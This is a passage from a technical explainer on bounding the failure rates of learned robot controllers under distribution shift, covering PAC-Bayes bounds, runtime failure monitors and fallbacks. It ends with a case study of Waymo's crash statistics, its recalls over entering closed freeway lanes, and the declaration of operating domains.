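The first entry in the last column is based on an assumed 88 collisions, the number expected at the true rate. The other two entries follow from the reported test results.

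These comparisons give the fresh test extra data, though. If the developers have only 1,000 fields in total, train on 500 and see 42 collisions in the other 500, the binomial limit is 11.7 per cent, about the same as the PAC-Bayes limit of 12.1 per cent from training on all 1,000. With 100 fields in total, PAC-Bayes gives a lower limit. Using all 100 for both training and computing the bound gives 17.8 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent from four collisions in 50 held-out fields.

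The training-data bound is therefore most useful when cases are scarce and a good prior is available. When a simulator can generate another 10,000 fields in minutes, a held-out test is better for certification, even if the developers trained the controller with the PAC-Bayes penalty. Both bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the cases, although Majumdar and colleagues derive a version that allows for a limited shift in that distribution.

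The assessor can compute both limits and use the lower one, provided that their probabilities of being wrong add up to no more than the permitted $\delta$. For an overall 99 per cent guarantee, each limit could be computed at 99.5 per cent confidence. When the assessor and the developers are different people, a held-out test is also easier to check, because the assessor can choose the fresh cases and watch the runs. The assessor can check a training-data bound only through the developers' records of when they fixed the prior and which cases they had already used.

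## Allowing for conditions that differ from the data

Controllers are nearly always used in conditions that differ from those that produced the data. Extending a bound to the conditions of use requires an assumption about how the two differ.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose engineers train and test a delivery robot only on asphalt, and an operator then wants to use it in a warehouse with a resin floor. The resin might grip as well as asphalt, in which case the robot always stops in time, or it might be slippery, in which case the robot always hits something. These two cases are identical on asphalt, so every training run and test trial is equally likely in both.

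Suppose a procedure uses these data to compute an upper limit on the failure rate in the warehouse, and the limit is correct with at least 99 per cent probability in any world. In the slippery world the failure rate is 100 per cent, so the procedure must return 100 per cent for at least 99 per cent of datasets. The other world produces the same datasets with the same probabilities, so the procedure returns 100 per cent just as often there, even though the robot never fails. A limit that must hold under every possible shift therefore gives no useful information about the failure rate.

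A useful bound is still possible if new kinds of case are rare. Suppose a share $q$ of future cases are of a new kind and the rest follow the original distribution, where the risk is $R$. If the controller fails in every new case, which is the worst possibility, the risk in use is

$$R'=(1-q)R+q.$$

If 5 per cent of deliveries cross resin and $R$ is at most 3 per cent, the limit is 7.9 per cent. The operator has to get $q$ from delivery plans or site records, because the robot's own data contain no information about it.

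### A limit on the size of the shift

Majumdar and colleagues extended their PAC-Bayes bound to conditions that differ from the training conditions by a limited amount. They assume that $\mathrm{KL}(D'\Vert D)$ is at most some number $B$, where $D$ is the training distribution and $D'$ is the distribution in use. This KL divergence compares two distributions over cases, whereas the one in the basic bound compares two distributions over controllers.

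Developers first compute the ordinary PAC-Bayes limit on the risk $R$ in the training conditions. They then find the largest $R'$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(R'\Vert R)\le B.$$

This second step works because recording only whether each case failed or succeeded cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence between the two failure rates is therefore never larger than the divergence between the distributions. If the limit on the failure rate is 7.0 per cent in the training conditions and $B$ is 0.0819, the limit in use is 19.4 per cent.

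The researchers tested the method on a new set of obstacle fields. In each field, all the cylinders had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. Small radii were more common in training, where the average was 0.49 metres. In the test fields every radius was equally likely, so the average was 0.60 metres. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.0819. With 5,000 training fields, the guaranteed upper limit on the collision rate in the test conditions was 19.7 per cent, and the true rate was about 8.2 per cent.

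For comparison, they also trained controllers directly on fields with the new radii and computed the ordinary bound:

| Training fields | Limit in the new conditions, from fields with the old radii | Limit in the new conditions, from fields with the new radii |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.3% | 26.2% |
| 500 | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 9.6% |

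Each of these controllers actually collided in about 8 per cent of fields with the new radii. The old data were good enough for training, but 500 fields from the new conditions gave a tighter guarantee than 10,000 from the old ones. More old data would not make the old-data guarantee as tight, because the allowance for the shift stays the same. Even an operator who knew that the collision rate in the training conditions was exactly 5.4 per cent would get a limit of about 17 per cent on the rate in the new conditions.

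Finding $B$ is the harder problem. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they had written both generators. Nobody has the two formulas for city streets or hospital patients, and a sample from each cannot rule out rare cases that neither sample contains.

The KL divergence is also infinite if the new conditions include anything that had no chance of occurring in training. If one field in a million contained a cylinder 1.2 metres in radius, the method would give no guarantee, although such fields could raise the collision rate by at most one in a million. The KL limit can therefore cover only changes in how often familiar cases occur, and new kinds of case need the separate allowance $q$.

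### Reweighting when only the inputs change

If the operator knows how the mix of cases will change, the assessor can correct for it directly. The method assumes that the controller will fail as often as before in any given case, and that only the frequencies of the cases differ. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Each test case gets a weight,

$$w(E)=\frac{D'(E)}{D(E)},$$

and the average of $w(E)\,C(\pi,E)$ over the old cases estimates the risk in the new conditions.

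Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 test runs, 950 in dry weather and 50 in wet weather, but will be used in a city where half its runs will be wet. To match the city, each wet test run gets a weight of $0.5/0.05=10$ and each dry one about 0.53. If the robot failed in 19 dry runs and 5 wet ones, the raw failure rate is 2.4 per cent and the reweighted rate is 6 per cent.

The reweighted figure is much less certain, because 50 runs now supply half of the evidence. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

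$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx190,$$

so the 1,000 runs are worth about 190 runs in the new city. If 99 per cent of runs there were wet, they would be worth only 51.

With two kinds of weather, the assessor can get an exact guarantee by bounding each separately at 97.5 per cent confidence. The upper limits are 21.8 per cent for wet runs and 3.1 per cent for dry ones, which average to about 12 per cent. If the assessor instead assumed that the weather would stay the same, the 1,000 runs would give a limit of 3.4 per cent. Another 200 wet runs would tighten the limit far more than another 1,000 dry ones.

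Reweighting becomes impractical when many conditions change at once, because the weights multiply. Ten independent changes that would each halve the effective sample size would together divide it by 1,024. For camera images, engineers usually have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. If the classifier separates them perfectly, none of the old images are similar enough to the new ones for reweighting to work.

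The assumption can also fail without anyone noticing. If the wet test runs all took place in summer and the robot will operate in autumn, fallen leaves may make it slip more often on wet ground. Weighting by rain alone would then give a precise estimate for summer conditions rather than autumn ones.

### Limits on how fast the right answer can change

A different assumption reaches beyond the range of the data. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, start from a simple consequence. If the true function and the network both have constant $L$, and the network fits the training measurements exactly, its error at a new input is at most

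$$2Ld+\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest training input and $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible measurement error. Over the distance $d$, the true function can move by $Ld$ in one direction and the network by $Ld$ in the other. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this limit necessarily grows as the input moves away from the data.

For the car that slows at 6 metres per second squared, the slope of braking distance against speed rises to 10 metres per m/s at 60 m/s. With training data up to 30 m/s and no measurement error, the limit on the error at 60 m/s is $2\times10\times30=600$ metres. This limit is correct but too loose to be useful, since the real error was 75 metres and the braking distance is 300 metres.

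Knowing how fast the slope can change gives a much better result. The slope of the true curve rises by 1/6 for each extra metre per second, and the idealised network continues along the tangent at 30 m/s. Its error after another 30 m/s is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac16\times30^2=75\text{ metres},$$

exactly the real error. Ataei and colleagues use limits on higher derivatives in a similar way. Part of their network consists of splines, which are smooth curves assembled from polynomials, and they bound the splines' error between chosen training points. In the rest of the network, they scale down the weights during training whenever a layer could amplify differences too much.

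Ataei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle moving among others whose behaviour it had to learn. A planner proposed a path, and a safety filter changed the command as little as possible to keep the vehicle clear of the others, allowing for the error bound on their predicted motion. The method reduced the average collision rate from 1.8 to 1.1 per cent. Its guarantee depends on the assumed Lipschitz constants, and the bound failed more often when they set the constant too low.

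An assessor should ask how the constant that limits how fast the correct output can change with conditions was derived. For braking, it came from physics, but it holds only on a road with constant grip. On ice, the correct braking distance changes even at the same speed, so comparing conditions with the data by speed alone would not detect the difference. Steering may have no finite constant, because the best command can jump from one value to another. With camera images, a small difference in pixels can mean that a pedestrian is present in one image and absent from the other.

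### Detecting a shift by its cost

These assumptions are hard to verify before deployment, so operators also need to check for shifts in use. A runtime monitor that flags every unfamiliar input can produce many needless alarms, since new wallpaper may be unfamiliar without affecting the robot. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, instead monitor the cost of completed runs. If the controller has a guaranteed limit $\bar R$ on its risk in the training conditions, and its average cost over $n$ new runs is $\hat R'>\bar R$, Hoeffding's inequality shows that an average this high would occur with probability at most

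$$e^{-2n(\hat R'-\bar R)^2}$$

if the true risk were still within the limit.

With a failure-rate limit of 10 per cent, three failures in the first three runs give a probability below 1 per cent, which is strong evidence of a harmful shift, but three failures in ten runs give 45 per cent, which is little evidence of one. If the failure rate stayed at 30 per cent, the probability would take 38 runs to fall below 5 per cent. This calculation assumes the number of runs is fixed in advance, so an operator who checks after every run needs a sequential test.

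A real robot arm trained on mugs met the threshold for detecting a shift after three attempts to grasp bowls. In a drone simulation, reducing each field to four obstacles left the drone's average cost almost unchanged. Two standard novelty detectors, which use the outputs of the drone's own network, flagged 100 and 98.6 per cent of the groups of ten fields, while the cost-based method flagged 0.1 per cent. However, the cost-based method was slower to react to slightly harder fields and flagged fewer of them than the novelty detectors did.

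The cost-based method can also detect changes that the controller cannot observe. When the researchers pointed a fan at a real drone, the wind did not show in its depth images, but the drone flew closer to obstacles. At the strongest setting, about 5 metres per second, the method detected a shift. A monitor that used only the images or the network's outputs could not have detected it.

The drawback is that failures must happen before the monitor can respond. Farid and colleagues reduced this problem for the drone by using a graded penalty that rose as the drone came within 30 centimetres of an obstacle, so near misses counted as evidence. The result for ten real flights through narrower gaps still fell short of the threshold. This kind of monitor suits an operator who can tolerate a few failures, such as dropped mugs, before withdrawing the controller.

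### Predicting a failure during the run

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to predict whether a drone would collide. This network received the four most recent depth images, 20 times a second. The drone took about half a second to stop, so the alarm had to come at least ten images before a collision to prevent it.

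The researchers used 10,000 simulated environments to set a prior and another 10,000 to compute a PAC-Bayes bound on the predictor's error rate. The bound covers both missed collisions and false alarms. They tested random obstacle fields and then a harder arrangement with extra obstacles hidden behind the visible ones.

| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs with a collision, without the predictor | 25.3% | 51.4% |
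| Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Real collisions predicted | 2 of 2 | 9 of 9 |
| False alarms in real runs without a collision | 1 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

The researchers checked each alarm by repeating the run with the predictor switched off. The predictor caught all 11 real collisions. Even if these were independent cases from one distribution, they would show only that the rate of missed collisions is below 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In tests of a robot arm grasping mugs, the predictor missed one of seven failures in one setting and raised three false alarms in 23 successful runs.

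A failure predictor can have a low overall error rate and still be useless. If the controller fails in 2 per cent of runs, a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 98 per cent of the time. Farid and colleagues show with a small example that training for overall accuracy can produce such a predictor, even with unlimited data. They therefore derive separate bounds on the rates of missed failures and false alarms, and let developers choose how much more weight to give a missed failure than a false alarm. To get a useful bound on missed failures, developers need enough examples of failure, however many successful runs they have.

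### Setting the alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the score that triggers the alarm. Conformal prediction is a way of setting such a threshold from examples without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version for controllers that generate their actions at random:

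1. Run the finished controller and keep $M$ independent successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these scores and set the threshold at position $\lceil(M+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate.

With 99 successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th lowest score, since $100\times0.95=95$. If that score is 0.62, the monitor sounds an alarm whenever the score exceeds 0.62. A new successful run from the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 runs. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This guarantee covers the whole run because each run is ranked by its highest score. With fewer than 19 successful runs, no finite threshold can guarantee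 a 5 per cent rate.

Farid and colleagues point out that the 5 per cent in this kind of guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, while the operator has only one. With 99 runs and continuous scores, a threshold set at the fifth-highest score will have a true false-alarm rate above 5 per cent for about 44 per cent of calibration sets, and above 8 per cent for about 9 per cent of them. When there is only one threshold, setting it at the second-highest score reduces the 44 per cent to about 4 per cent, but the monitor will then miss more failures.

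Other detectors use variants of this method. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets one threshold per task, at the level that 90 per cent of the calibration runs never exceed. *FailureSpot* (2026), which monitors π0, OpenVLA and a related model, varies the threshold over the run because scores can rise and fall during a normal task.

Neither a high detection rate nor an early alarm is enough by itself to show that a failure detector works well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* reports balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, and notes that a detector can achieve a low detection time by raising an alarm immediately in every run. Even a detector with good balanced accuracy can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, a detector that flags 90 per cent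 of failures and 10 per cent of successes gives 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

Calibration on successful runs guarantees nothing about the detection rate, because it uses no data from failures. As in the two-worlds argument, a new kind of failure can produce the same scores as a success, and no calibration on familiar runs would reveal it. The false-alarm guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. If evening light raises the score of every run, successful runs may set off the alarm far more than 5 per cent of the time.

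Developers can deliberately vary the conditions used to train and calibrate the monitor, an approach *SAFECAST* (2026) studies for vision-language-action models. This prepares the monitor for the changes the developers chose, so an assessor should test it on others. For each kind of failure, the test report should state how many failures occurred, how many the monitor caught, and how much time each alarm left for a response.

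### Keeping the controller near its data

Sometimes the controller itself causes the shift by moving into states unlike its training data, as happens when its errors compound. One safeguard is to use a density model to estimate how common each combination of state and action was in the training data, and to forbid uncommon actions. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, explain that this can fail because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a state where every available action is rare.

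Suppose the minimum density is 0.1. Action A has density 0.5 but leads to a state where the best available action has density 0.01. Action B has density 0.2 and leads to states where some action always has density of at least 0.2. The simple rule permits both and would prefer A. A Lyapunov density model instead scores each action by the lowest density the machine will have to pass through afterwards, assuming the best possible choices from then on:

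$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\ldots}\ \max_{t\ge0}\,\big[-\ln P(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the density of the training data. Low density gives a high score, so A scores 4.6 and B scores 1.6. The limit is $-\ln 0.1=2.3$, which rules out A. If the model is exact, a machine that starts within the limit can always find an action that keeps it there. Checking the density a few steps further ahead is not an adequate substitute, because for any fixed planning distance, Kang and colleagues construct a case where the dead end lies just beyond it.

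In practice, a neural network has to learn $G$ from the same data, and the guarantee weakens as the network's errors grow. Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulated glucose control, a lunar lander and a one-legged hopping robot. The hopper fell over with a loose limit, hopped to its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one. Standing still kept it close to its data but did not accomplish the task.

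The method also depends on how the engineers collected the data. If they mostly recorded an unstable machine taking random actions, there may be few familiar states in which it can remain. Recordings of a controller that stabilises the machine, with some variation in its actions, provide many more. The controller can still make mistakes near the data, and the method cannot prevent an outside change, such as rain or a new obstacle, from putting the machine in unfamiliar conditions.

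### Handing over to a backup controller

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe way to respond. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues trained one controller to move an indoor robot to a target and a slower backup controller to avoid obstacles. Before the robot carries out an action from the first controller, another network predicts how close the robot would come to an obstacle if the backup took over after that action. If the predicted clearance is below a chosen margin, the backup acts instead.

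This network learned from distances, so it could learn from near misses as well as collisions. Across five settings, it had 26 to 54 per cent fewer collisions in new environments than earlier methods that learned only from collisions. The researchers also computed a PAC-Bayes bound for the complete system, including the backup. In rooms with realistic layouts, the bound guaranteed with 99 per cent confidence that at least 79.4 per cent of runs would have no collision, compared with 36.7 per cent for an earlier method without a backup. This guarantee still allows a collision in about one run in five, and it holds only for rooms from the same distribution.

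A wider safety margin was not always better. When Hsu and colleagues increased it from 0.05 to 0.10, the average success rate in the realistic rooms rose from 67.8 to 78.6 per cent, but at 0.15 it fell to 76.2 per cent. In one run with the widest margin, the alarm worked and the robot avoided the first obstacle, but the backup then steered it away from the target and towards a wall, where it could not escape.

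An assessor should test the fallback from the states in which the monitor's alarms actually occur. Stopping is a safe fallback for a robot arm holding a mug, but a drone needs clear space for the half second it takes to stop. An insulin pump can stop at once, but the insulin already delivered keeps lowering the patient's glucose. The fallback also has less time to work if the monitor updates only when the controller plans a new chunk of actions. If the fallback is also a learned controller, it needs the same checks outside its training data as the main one.

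When a monitor can switch a system from its learned controller to a fallback, the system's failure rate depends on both the monitor and the fallback. Suppose the controller alone would fail in 10 per cent of runs, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of those failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other runs. Missed failures then account for 2 per cent of all runs, and alarms occur in 12.5 per cent. If the fallback fails after one alarm in ten, it adds 1.25 percentage points, for a total of 3.25 per cent. If it fails after half of the genuine alarms, because those come in the most difficult states, and never after a false one, the total is 6 per cent. The assessor can avoid multiplying separate estimates by freezing the controller, monitor and fallback together and using fresh trials to bound the failure rate of the whole system. Those trials need to come from the conditions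 of use, since a shift in conditions can make all three fail in the same run.

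## Judging an automated driving system

A robotaxi company can run all the checks described so far on its own cars. Regulators and city governments usually have less evidence, mainly crash counts from the fleet and the filings a company makes after a defect. They also have to judge the whole automated driving system, which combines learned components with maps, hand-written rules and remote staff.

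In 2026, these two kinds of evidence seemed to conflict for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction.

### The miles needed to bound a rare harm

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their reliability. Their human benchmark, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of no deaths in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

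$$m=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

This is the $3/n$ rule applied to miles instead of trials. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles.

A system with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test by completing 275 million miles without a death. Demonstrating a smaller advantage, such as a death rate 20 per cent below the human one, would take more than 10 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

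Large commercial fleets can now drive such distances, but only after deployment, so the public bears the risk while the evidence is collected. Waymo's total rose from over 220 million miles in March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), to about 271 million in June. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes during those miles, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo's software changes much faster than that. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo limited a defect to software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 miles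 per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. The dates suggest that an update introduced the fault. If so, the miles driven before the August release were no evidence about it. Even at the 2026 pace, the fleet would cover only about 40 million miles in the eleven weeks between those releases.

A developer who wants to count miles driven before an update should have to show that the update could not have affected the driving. Discarding those miles would be too strict if the update changed only the passenger's screen.

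### Waymo's crash record

Safety can be tested over fewer miles when the outcome being measured is more common. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, counting crashes regardless of fault. By its benchmark, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the 271 million miles its cars had driven by June 2026. At that rate, 14 million miles without such a crash would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system was no worse than human drivers on this measure.

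Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Outcome | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from these counts, assuming that the human benchmark is exactly known and that Waymo's crashes are independent. The real uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger, but chance still cannot plausibly explain differences of this size.

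In a journal paper covering an earlier 56.7 million miles, Waymo also broke the results down by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent than in the human benchmark, those involving pedestrians 92 per cent, and those involving cyclists 82 per cent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found an advantage. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. This figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82 per cent, since the outcome, the years and the cities all differ. Although Waymo's combined crash rate was lower than that of human drivers,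 the study found that its rate in Austin was higher.

The human benchmark limits what these comparisons can establish. In an edition of its safety data covering miles through December 2025, Waymo described its benchmarks as crash rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz add that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. The total of 271 million miles is close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's test but does not satisfy it. The test also requires one unchanged system and no deaths, and its benchmark is a national average over all kinds of road.

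### Entries into closed freeway lanes

On 17 June 2026, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,871 automated driving systems, all the fifth-generation ones that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) contains Waymo's account of the events. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes meant to improve the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone.

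Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one.

Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). According to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

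Press accounts disagree about the date of the last group. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) cites the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as saying that three cars entered Route 101 on 5 November, which would be before the update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the entry in the previous week, which fits the filing's date of 9 November. The date determines whether the update had already failed.

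California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. The DMV cited the construction zones and a car that had tried to pass police vehicles while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo still had no permanent remedy when it filed the November recall. A separate recall filed on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

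Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, had criticised Waymo's approach after the June recall in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He described construction zones as the third problem, after flooded roads and stopped school buses, for which a quick fix had led to further incidents and then a recall. He argued that a company that put safety first would have investigated thoroughly after the first entry on 11 April. More entries followed both the June remedy and the November update, which strengthens his criticism.

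### What the filings show about learned components

The filings do not show that a neural network extrapolated. Waymo left the NHTSA form's field for the cause of the defect empty in both the June filing and the July amendment. In the description of the defect, Waymo wrote that cars may enter construction zones by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" them. It did not say which components were responsible, or whether any of them were learned.

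These two failures need different explanations. If a car recognised the closed lane but entered it to avoid another hazard, its perception may have worked, with the fault in how the system weighed the two dangers. Engineers could have set those weights by hand, or a network could have learned them. If the car failed to recognise the closure, a network may have misread unfamiliar cones, but an out-of-date map or a missing rule could also have been the cause. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, and as part of the remedy Waymo changed how it identifies planned construction zones and gave remote staff more scope to help. This suggests that information from outside the car could have kept some cars out of these zones, whatever their networks did.

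Waymo's engineers could test these explanations by replaying the cars' recorded sensor data and checking whether the perception system reported the cones. If it did not, they could count similar arrangements of cones in the training data, then change the spacing, lighting and number of cones one at a time to see where recognition fails. If failures increase as the scenes differ more from the training cases, extrapolation is a likely cause. To test the planning stage separately, they could give it the correct position of the closed lane and run the scene again in simulation. If the car still enters the lane, the planning stage is at fault, and training on more pictures of cones would not fix it.

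An outside assessor who cannot run these experiments should treat the cause as unknown. The entries are still strong evidence that the complete system was unreliable in these scenes.

### How both records can be true

An average failure rate combines the rates in different types of scene. If a share $p_k$ of trips includes scene type $k$ and the system fails in a fraction $R_k$ of those trips, then, with each trip assigned to one type, the overall rate is

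$$R=\sum_k p_k R_k.$$

A scene that occurs once in 10,000 trips and always causes a failure adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A system that succeeds in 99.9 per cent of trips could therefore fail at every closed lane, if closed lanes are that rare.

Random test trips are unlikely to expose such a fault. A run of 3,000 trips without a failure is enough to put the overall failure rate below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but there is a 74 per cent chance that none of those trips included the scene. Testers would need about 30,000 trips for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once.

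Waymo's crash comparison is even less likely to reveal the problem, because a car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything does not count as a crash. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries in the 13 events behind the June recall, and Waymo reported none in the 11 events behind the November recall. These events also happened on freeways, while the human benchmarks are for surface streets.

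Twenty-four entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is harmless. If the entries were independent, the upper limit on the probability of a collision would be just under 12 per cent per entry, at 95 per cent confidence. But cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same place, so the groups of entries on 19 April, 18 May and 9 November may each count as one case. There would then be at most 12 independent cases, and the limit would rise to about 22 per cent.

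The crash record still limits how much total harm a rare scene can be causing on the streets it covers. Suppose trips average five miles, one in 10,000 includes a scene that the car always mishandles, and one in 100 of these failures causes a serious-injury crash. That scene would cause one such crash per million trips, or per five million miles, which is about the human benchmark for all causes. Over 271 million miles, it would have caused about 54. Waymo's cars had about three from all causes, which rules out such a scene on the streets in the comparison, but not on freeways.

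A small increase in average risk can be a large increase for particular people. People who repair freeways at night spend whole shifts inside closed lanes. Their risk depends on how often the system fails at closures, and fewer crashes at intersections do not offset it.

The filings do not give that failure rate, because they count entries but not the closures the cars handled correctly. Thirteen entries in 20 encounters would be a failure rate of 65 per cent, while 13 in 20,000 would be 0.065 per cent. Seven cars failed on one day, which makes a purely random error unlikely but does not establish the rate. A regulator should require companies to report encounters as well as failures.

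### Testing by type of scene

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails at fewer than 5 per cent of closed lanes, developers need 59 independent encounters without a failure. At one encounter per 10,000 trips, that would take about 590,000 ordinary trips. Developers can test such rare scenes far more often by staging them on a closed course or in simulation.

The total number of trials remains manageable for a longer list of scenes. With 20 scene types and a 5 per cent chance that any of the limits is wrong, each limit needs 99.75 per cent confidence. This takes 117 failure-free trials per scene type, or 2,340 in all. The assessor can then multiply each limit by the scene's frequency and the harm a failure would do, to decide which scenes need more trials.

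The staged encounters have to vary as real ones do, because repeating one arrangement of cones 59 times gives little more evidence than a single trial. In Phoenix the cars passed signs on a ramp, in the Bay Area they drove between cones, and on Interstate 280 the obstruction was a line of moving police cars. A developer who repeated only the Phoenix layout after April could have passed every trial and still missed the failure in May.

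A period without entries after a fix is a poor substitute for these trials. Suppose entries occur once every two weeks on average. Even if a fix does nothing, there is a 14 per cent chance of four weeks without an entry. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the fix has at least halved the rate would take 12 weeks without an entry, with the cars driving on freeways as much as before.

A human benchmark is also more informative when it covers the same driving situation. For the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses. A similar figure for closed lanes would show whether the robotaxis enter them more often than people do, which the overall crash comparison cannot show.

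No list of scenes is complete, but the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a rough idea of how often unlisted scenes will occur. If 12 types of problem scene each occurred exactly once in 100,000 trips, about 12 in every 100,000 future trips will probably include a type that nobody has recorded. The estimate assumes that future trips resemble past ones, so it does not apply to a new city or a first winter with snow.

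### Declaring an operating domain

An operating domain, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to drive. In California, the manufacturer must declare it when applying to the DMV for a deployment permit, and needs approval before expanding the area where the cars operate. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) traces how Waymo's domain grew. In 2022 it included San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more of Northern and Southern California, along with a new vehicle, in November 2025.

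A map boundary cannot exclude temporary conditions, because a street inside it can be clear one day and flooded, without power or full of traffic cones the next. Waymo described one such case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, in which an unoccupied car reached an impassable flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road on 20 April 2026. San Diego's transit agency, objecting to Waymo's expansion, feared that the cars would block streets and trolley tracks, and cited a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. A declared domain should therefore list conditions as well as places, and give the evidence for each.

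The system also needs a way to stay inside its domain. Excluding "freeway lanes closed for construction" would achieve little if the car enters them because it doesn't recognise them. The boundary has to depend on information that is available even when the car's perception fails, such as the type of road, the schedule of planned closures or a flood warning, which operators can check before sending a car. Taking the fleet off freeways meets this requirement because the map shows which roads are freeways. It also removes the hazard there without anyone having to find the cause. However, it ends the freeway service and doesn't address how the cars respond to closed lanes on ordinary streets.

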